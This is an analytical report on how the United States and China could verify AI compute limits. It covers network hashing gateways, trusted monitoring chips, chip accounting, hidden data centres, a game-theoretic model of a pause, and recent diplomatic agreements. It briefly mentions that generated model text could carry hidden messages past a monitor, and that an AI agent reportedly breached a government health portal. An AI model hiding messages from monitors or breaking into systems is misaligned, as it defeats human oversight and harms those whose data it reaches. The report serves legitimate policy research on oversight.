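If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰). The chance is the same whether the data centre produced a million records or a trillion. Smaller violations require more checks. If 0.01% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have only a 27% chance of finding one, and the inspector would need about 32,000 to get back to 96%.

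The formula assumes that the facility recognises every false record it checks. If it recognised only half of them, the 96% would fall to about 80%. Honest records could also fail to match. If this happened once in 1,000 checks, an honest host would produce about three mismatches in 3,200 checks, as many as a host that had falsified 0.1% of its records. The design therefore depends on exact re-running.

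Storage seems affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the host of a data centre with 100,000 chips would have to keep at most about 1.26 billion gigabytes a year. At early 2026 prices, the disks would cost roughly €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

### What the gateway leaves out

Nobody has built this system at scale. Cankaya and colleagues tested parts of the design in a software simulation that handled 39 megabits a second, but a single data centre link often carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. Most of the components exist separately, and stock exchanges already use similar network taps to record trades. A few engineers might be able to build a small demonstration in a few months, but it would provide little evidence of how well the system would resist a government's attempts to defeat it.

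The design covers what leaves a data centre, so it does not directly show what happens inside. It would make the results of undeclared work harder to take out through the monitored cables. It would also help to account for the chips' time, since a host that can prove what its chips produced has less capacity left to hide. To establish that no training took place, the inspector would still need power sensors or taps between the chips.

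Cankaya and colleagues also leave the building's physical security, undeclared data centres and the legality of declared work to others. They do not limit hidden messages in incoming traffic. Outgoing traffic could still carry some hidden messages too, mainly in the text that the models generate, and the researchers consider this the biggest unsolved problem.

The claim that no mutually trusted processor is needed applies to the gateway, but not necessarily to the facility that repeats the work. That facility receives the original data, so the host must trust that nothing will leak from it, and the inspector must trust its results. Cankaya and colleagues suggest using similar taps there to control what goes in and out. This could work, but the whole agreement would then depend on guarding one shared building.

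Timing is another difficulty. Daley points out that discovering a forbidden run after the host has trained and copied the model gives the inspector information but no warning. With the numbers above, a run could finish in 29 days, so monthly checks might come too late. The inspector would have to check continuously or every few days and be able to demand quick answers.

### A chip that both states could trust

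Cankaya and colleagues avoid a shared processor because it would be very hard to prove it safe. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) surveyed ways to detect tampering at each stage from a chip's design to its manufacture, and concluded that no single technique gives enough protection. They recommend combining several techniques, applying the strictest checks to the most important chips, and having neutral organisations carry out the checks.

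The two states are more likely to be able to trust a separate monitoring device than an AI chip. A finished AI chip is hard to examine without destroying it, and Harack and colleagues point out that a new safeguard built into AI chips would take years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computing power. A monitoring device only has to do a narrow job, such as measuring power or calculating hashes, so an older, simpler chip may be enough. The two states could watch each other make that chip in an older factory.

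Another option is an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. A saboteur in the factory would not know which circuits to attack, because they would not exist yet. Cankaya and colleagues prefer FPGAs for the gateway.

So the evidence doesn't rule out a small device that both governments could accept, but it gives little support for trusting an AI chip in the same way. Researchers are still specifying what to build. Oxford University's Hardware AI Governance Lab expected to publish its first design profile for governance hardware in late 2026, with proof-of-concept systems to follow.

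### Could better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley mainly argues that solving one verification problem in AI can make another worse. AI is the subject of the agreement, a tool for analysing the evidence, and a source of new ways to evade the rules. Better analysis reveals more about compliance, but the host may share less for fear of what else it might reveal. A technically stronger monitor can therefore make agreement harder to reach.

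Suppose the inspector insists on an 80% chance of detecting a forbidden run, and the host will tolerate at most 20 points of leaked secrets (both numbers are invented). Each unit of access raises the chance of detection and leaks more secrets.

| | Detection per unit of access | Leakage per unit | Access needed | Total leakage | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present analysis | 8 points | 1.5 points | 10 units | 15 points | Yes |
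| Better analysis | 10 points | 3 points | 8 units | 24 points | No |
| Better analysis, half the leakage filtered out | 10 points | 1.5 points | 8 units | 12 points | Yes |

In the second row, the inspector needs less access than before, but the agreement fails because leakage has grown faster than detection. Better analysis would have helped if detection had grown faster. Daley's argument therefore shows that better monitoring can do harm, but it doesn't show that it usually will.

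The third row corresponds to Daley's remedy, which he calls filterability. The parties should be able to separate evidence of compliance from other secrets, both technically and in how the monitoring body works, and the host should be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. Daley says it is conjecture whether this is possible against a state with strong intelligence services. He cites one method that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but considers that far from a whole monitoring system. No technical filter can stop intelligence agencies from combining the results with what they learn elsewhere.

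The hashing gateway partly meets this requirement, because the host can see everything the inspector receives. But the inspector can still count the hashes. If each hash covers a fixed number of packets, the count would show roughly how busy the data centre was from hour to hour, which is the kind of pattern that worries Daley.

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic. In their July 2025 report, they judged that nobody could yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but that a robust system was possible within a few years if the main governments made a serious effort. They made some pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could train large models across many small sites and that armies and intelligence agencies would use the same technology. They describe two systems, one based on confidential computing and the other on hashed network traffic, and suggest running both so that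 a flaw in one would not defeat the whole scheme.

Research since then supports some of this optimism. By late 2026, researchers had produced a fairly complete gateway design, re-run inference exactly and got good results from a power sensor on one chip. This work does not amount to a working system for a large data centre. But Harack and colleagues made their estimate conditional on political will, so slow progress without it does not prove them wrong, and the years of effort they had in mind may not have begun.

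The main disagreement is about where political will comes from. Harack and colleagues treat it as something governments must supply before engineers can finish their work, though they also expect better tools to make more agreements possible, and give the example of new ways of verifying missiles before the INF Treaty. Daley thinks monitoring itself can reduce political will, by frightening the host's security services or giving opponents of an agreement new doubts to exploit. The INF talks fit either view, since inspections became acceptable partly through new methods and partly because Soviet political leaders stopped deferring to their generals.

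Daley also argues against waiting for perfect monitoring, because computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Better algorithms can produce the same abilities from a smaller training run, and some models improve when they spend more computation on each answer, without further training. By the time inspectors could measure training runs precisely, the threshold might no longer catch the models that worried governments.

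He recommends joint tests in short cycles, starting with unofficial ones if necessary, before governments settle their negotiating positions. The testers would agree in advance on what kind of cheating to look for, and independent teams would reproduce the results. The tests would also measure what information each tool leaks, which the power-sensor experiment did not. The gateway would be a cheap place to start, since Cankaya and colleagues think a first demonstration would need only one AI server, the gateway and a second server to repeat the first one's work.

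## Undeclared computing power: what Washington and Beijing can each see

Power sensors and network gateways only help at data centres that inspectors know about. To look for unknown data centres, the United States and China must each start from what they can see without the other's help, and they do not see the same things.

### Two views

In the table, "documented" means public records or published research support the entry. "Inference" means the entry follows from how the industry works, but nobody has published proof. Intelligence agencies on both sides keep what they know secret.

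| Source | Washington's view of China | Beijing's view of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Export licences and American sellers' records, usually up to the first buyer (documented) | Published revenue of American sellers (documented), but probably not their customer records (inference) |
| Foundry output | Probably some access to the records of TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most advanced chips (inference) | TSMC's published revenue, but not its orders by customer (documented) |
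| Domestic production | Estimates of Chinese output, partly from taking chips apart (documented) | Much the same as foundry output, since American designers rely mostly on TSMC (documented) |
| Power and cooling, from space | Sites above about 10 megawatts (documented) | The same (inference) |
| Company filings | Spending by listed firms such as Alibaba, but much less on private ones such as ByteDance (documented) | Quarterly spending by the largest data-centre builders, and many local permits (documented) |
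| Publications | Many leading models with public weights (documented) | Mostly closed leading models (documented) |
| Staff and spies | Probably harder, because China controls its press and punishes leaks severely (inference) | Probably easier, because staff change jobs and talk to reporters (inference) |

The largest difference is in chip sales, because American law applies to the seller. The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Washington should learn more about data centres in those countries from the licence applications.

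Sales records will reveal much less about smuggling. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) thought that smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China. This tenfold range suggests that chips quickly become hard to trace after their first sale.

Beijing has no legal power over American chip designers, but it may have other sources of information. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The allegation does not establish that Beijing learned anything about chip sales. Chinese suppliers may be a more useful source. They make many of the optical parts that connect chips in American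 data centres, so their order books could show how fast the Americans are building.

Washington knows much less about chips that China makes itself, since these never pass through an American seller. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its AI chips that year. Only Beijing could check that number against the factory's records.

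A foundry's records can also show the correct number of chips but the wrong customer. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC, which American rules had barred from supplying Huawei since 2020. TSMC had apparently made the chip for another Chinese company.

Public documents reveal more about America's computing power than about China's. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by Epoch AI, a research group, of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller or unknown owners elsewhere. An older survey probably undercounted the world's data centres partly because it missed Chinese sites.

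Washington can learn more from publications than Beijing can, because outsiders can study a Chinese model with public weights and estimate how much computing power its developer used. This is harder with a closed American model.

Beijing would also lose its advantage from company filings if the United States wanted to hide something. Scher and colleagues argue that even a classified government project would probably have bought its chips through traceable channels. That should reassure Washington more than Beijing, because American companies would hold many of the records of an American project. To be equally confident, Beijing would need to see those records, which also list every other customer.

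### From the factory to the rack

An agreement could make up for some of these gaps by counting chips, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency accounts for uranium. The inspectors would start with the number of chips produced and subtract those they can find:

missing chips = chips produced − chips destroyed under supervision − chips counted at declared sites

To check production, inspectors would compare records from several companies. Only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that these chips need. If a type of chip uses eight stacks of memory and the memory firms delivered 8 million stacks for it, a foundry that reports making 900,000 chips would have to explain where the other 800,000 stacks went. Inspectors would then use sales records to trace the chips to server makers and data centres, and check serial numbers in the racks.

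Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would require each country to register every sizeable group of chips by location, type and, where possible, serial number, and to update the list at least every 90 days. A country would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until an international body certified their destruction. Without that rule, a country could falsely report that 2% of its chips had burned out and install them somewhere else.

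The count would have to be very accurate. The calculation below assumes that a chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as in the earlier example of a declared data centre, or about 10²¹ over 30 days. The thresholds come from the draft agreement, the 2023 American executive order and two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examine.

| Size of training run | Chips needed for 30 days | Share of 20.2 million chips worldwide | Share of 1.12 million chips attributed to China |
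|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 960 | 0.005% | 0.09% |
| 10²⁶ operations | 96,000 | 0.5% | 9% |
| 10²⁷ operations | 960,000 | 5% | 86% |

An error of 3% in the worldwide count is 606,000 chips. These could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about five days, or one of 10²⁷ in about seven weeks. An error of 3% in the Chinese count is only 33,600 chips, which would need almost three months to complete the 10²⁶ run. Counting each country separately therefore helps a lot, but only if inspectors know how many chips have crossed the border. Even the low estimate of smuggling, 100,000 chips, is about 9% of the chips attributed to China (some of which may be smuggled).

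The calculation treats all chips as equally fast, though they are not. Scher and colleagues also assume less precise arithmetic, which makes each H100 about two and a half times as fast as this calculation does, so a hidden run would need fewer chips. Errors in a count can also be deliberate, since a country that knows the inspectors will tolerate a 3% discrepancy can hide almost 3% of its chips.

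### Where a hidden cluster shows

The missing chips would need electricity and cooling. Since 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, 606,000 would draw roughly 600 megawatts, and a single site drawing that much power would be very hard to hide.

Koopmanschap and Barten work out how much harder a site is to spot as it gets smaller. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips needs large cooling equipment, which looks odd on such a small building. At 1,000, the roof has air-cooled units of a kind also used by hospitals and supermarkets. At 100, everything fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

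In a test, one researcher's program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is a very small sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, but they may not if the owner is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think concealment would be difficult at 100,000 H100-equivalents but cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

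Electricity records narrow the search for large data centres more than for small ones. By one estimate, between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough to visit. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, but so do many ordinary commercial buildings. A country could split 606,000 chips among about 600 buildings, with 1,000 in each. It would need staff at every building, and would have to either link the buildings for one training run or settle for many smaller runs.

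### Proposals for finding the rest

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into controlling known chips, controlling new chips, and finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as smaller amounts of computing power become a concern. New chips are easier to control because so few companies can make them that governments could halt production if they lost track of the chips.

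Their analysis assumes that somebody carries out the checks properly, and they say it does not cover how the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement. That is the hardest part for these two countries. Advanced chip production is concentrated in a place that the two governments do not both trust. Most of it is in Taiwan, which Beijing claims, and a growing share of China's own supply comes from factories that Washington cannot enter.

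Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance alone. Three apply to known data centres (chip records, network taps and power sensors), and the other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The second group seems the most important for hidden clusters, although devices at declared sites can at least show that the chips there have not gone elsewhere. The scheme uses satellite pictures only as a supplement.

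A government can use national intelligence without permission, but Baker and colleagues note that its findings are harder for other parties to verify, which is the problem of private evidence again. If Washington asked to inspect a Chinese warehouse without saying why, Beijing would have to decide whether the request was sincere or a way into a military site. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence in steps, starting with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, and finally a temporary shutdown of some chips. At least the early steps would place little burden on an honest host.

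Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would narrow the search by moving chips into fewer places. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone, so their terms are strict. Any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that an undeclared cluster of that size would need two years to complete a forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations.

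Large data centres could stay where they are under private ownership, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. The plan puts sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Its estimate for the smallest is two years, although the treaty text gives countries 120 days to consolidate all of them. A rival could easily mistake that delay for an attempt to hide chips.

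The plan relies on each government to search its own territory first. Police can seize sales records, question technicians and run sting operations against smugglers. Foreign inspectors would accompany some of this work and check samples of the records. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as only somewhat useful to a government collecting chips at home, but very useful to a foreign government checking the result. Whistleblowing would probably be much riskier in China than in the United States, so the same programme would give Beijing better information than it would give Washington.

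### Research that fits in a small room

Any limit on chips also weakens as AI methods improve. According to a study that Scher and colleagues cite, better methods have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued for two years, a training run that now needs 10,000 chips would need about 1,100. The smaller site would usually be unrecognisable in satellite images, unlike most 10,000-chip sites. The draft agreement therefore also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence.

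*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from work that used fewer than 8 H100-equivalents. That is half the computing power the draft agreement would leave unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Researchers do need more chips to confirm that an idea works at scale, which gives inspectors another chance to detect the work.

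Because there is so little hardware to find, the 28 methods he lists depend heavily on people and paperwork. Inspectors might work full-time inside AI companies, as they do at American nuclear power plants. An AI system might read a company's code and report only whether it contained forbidden work. Whistleblowers might receive rewards, and asylum for their families. International judges might issue search warrants at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows short-notice inspections of any facility, but no member has ever requested one, which weakens the precedent.

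The number of people to watch is fairly small. Scher estimates it at thousands or tens of thousands, and guesses that a legal ban would cut the effort going into such research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. The figure is also of little use for judging a government that has decided to cheat, since the researchers would then be obeying orders. AI systems may soon do most of this research. Inspectors could monitor an AI system more closely than a person without the same legal objections, but they would have to find it first, and it can be copied in moments.

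### A pause with a clock

All of this takes time, and the time available may shrink during the agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of which is six months behind the other in AI. Both stop improving their models, but their stocks of chips keep doubling every six months. A follower that secretly resumes work later in the pause therefore has more chips and catches up with the paused leader faster. Catching up takes 12 months if the follower resumes at the start of the pause, 8.61 months if it resumes after a year, and 5.74 months if it resumes after two.

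At first, catching up takes 12 months, twice the follower's lag, because the follower makes most of its early progress by adopting the leader's methods. As the follower gets closer, it has fewer of those methods left to adopt.

The two countries then play a game with invented payoffs. Each gets 2.5 from the pause and 1.0 from an open race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other does not find out in time. If the other does, it restarts its own programme and both are back in the race. Cheating stops paying once the chance of a timely discovery reaches

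(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 32%

While somebody is cheating, monitoring produces discoveries at random, at an average rate of m a month. The chance of at least one discovery within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), which is 32% when mw is 0.383. A shorter window therefore requires a higher m to keep the same chance of discovery.

Each country pays 27m for the monitoring. The pause is worth 1.5 more to it than the race, so it will accept an m of at most 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556. The shortest workable window is then

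0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | m needed to deter the follower | m needed to deter the leader | Most that either will accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.0319 | 0.0319 | 0.0556 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 | 0.0319 | 0.0556 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 | 0.0319 | 0.0556 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 | 0.0319 | 0.0556 |

The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on the countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts through month 31.8. After that, the game no longer applies, because Gan's pause lasts 36 months and the leader is due to restart before a cheating follower could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the pause never begins.

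The leader and the follower need different amounts of monitoring because Gan fixes the leader's window at 12 months. At month 18, deterring the follower takes about 1.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the leader. Both countries pay for the same amount of monitoring in the model, so the follower's shorter window determines that amount. If the United States is the leader, what it can see in China matters more than what China can see in the United States, yet China's own chip production is one of the things Washington sees least well.

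The leader, rather than the follower, becomes the harder one to deter if its window also shrinks as its chips multiply and a year of full-speed progress would give it a decisive advantage. Cooperation then ends at month 12.4. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it at the start would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

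Gan presents the dates as results of chosen inputs, and some of the assumptions are generous. The model assumes that every discovery is true and that both countries learn of it, which rules out false alarms and private evidence. It also assumes that the leader can restart at once. A one-month delay in restarting would bring the end forward to month 14.8, and a two-month delay to month 10.9. The 32% chance of discovery is enough to make cheating a bad choice on average, but a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. A government that would tolerate only a 20% chance of successful cheating would need an m of 0.134 even at the start, more than twice what either country will accept.

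However, the model assumes that a follower wins once it overtakes the paused leader, whereas in Gan's simulation the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first. The model also doesn't let the countries renegotiate. Slower growth in chips would let the pause last longer. If both countries promised to do the same safety research and could verify it, the pause would be more valuable and would extend to month 25.5.

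The model's most important omission is the security risk of exposing secrets, since its price of monitoring covers only staff and equipment. The pause cannot start if that price rises from 27 to more than 47, so a government's fear of exposure would prevent it by adding about three-quarters to the price. Coe and Vaynman's history suggests that governments have often feared exposure at least that much, though nobody has measured this fear for AI.

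### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The two governments have actually agreed to much less. After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, both announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Neither passage mentions verification. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would warrant using the channel or what the two sides would tell each other.

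In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news outlet Sputnik.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). China's state news agency was vaguer, reporting that Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). The Chinese summary of the meeting also promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no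 major breakthrough.

There is a reasonable case for starting this way. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that a likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. A government that found such a break-in might mistake it for a deliberate attack, and a quick message could prevent that misunderstanding without revealing where anyone's chips are.

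Triolo also pointed out that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and would need technical staff to handle the reports. An inspectorate would need similar staff and reporting rules. Scher and colleagues sketch a path to the treaty they propose, starting with a joint declaration by the two leaders, monitoring of AI developments and early research on verification. In the second stage, the two governments would set up secure channels between officials and exchange the locations and capacities of their data centres. Under that plan an incident channel is a sensible early step, but Washington and Beijing have not agreed to the data-centre exchange that should accompany it.

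The case that it settles little is stronger for now. Governments choose what to report through an incident channel, and one with a hidden data centre would not disclose it. The promise about military decisions is almost impossible to check from outside, since a missile fired on an officer's order looks the same as one fired by software. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Inspections of American data centres are therefore hard to imagine under his presidency.

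Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the two governments could agree to. He argued that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks about cooperation. Washington could still use the new channel to ask about a suspicious building in China, and Beijing about one in Texas, but neither has promised to answer.
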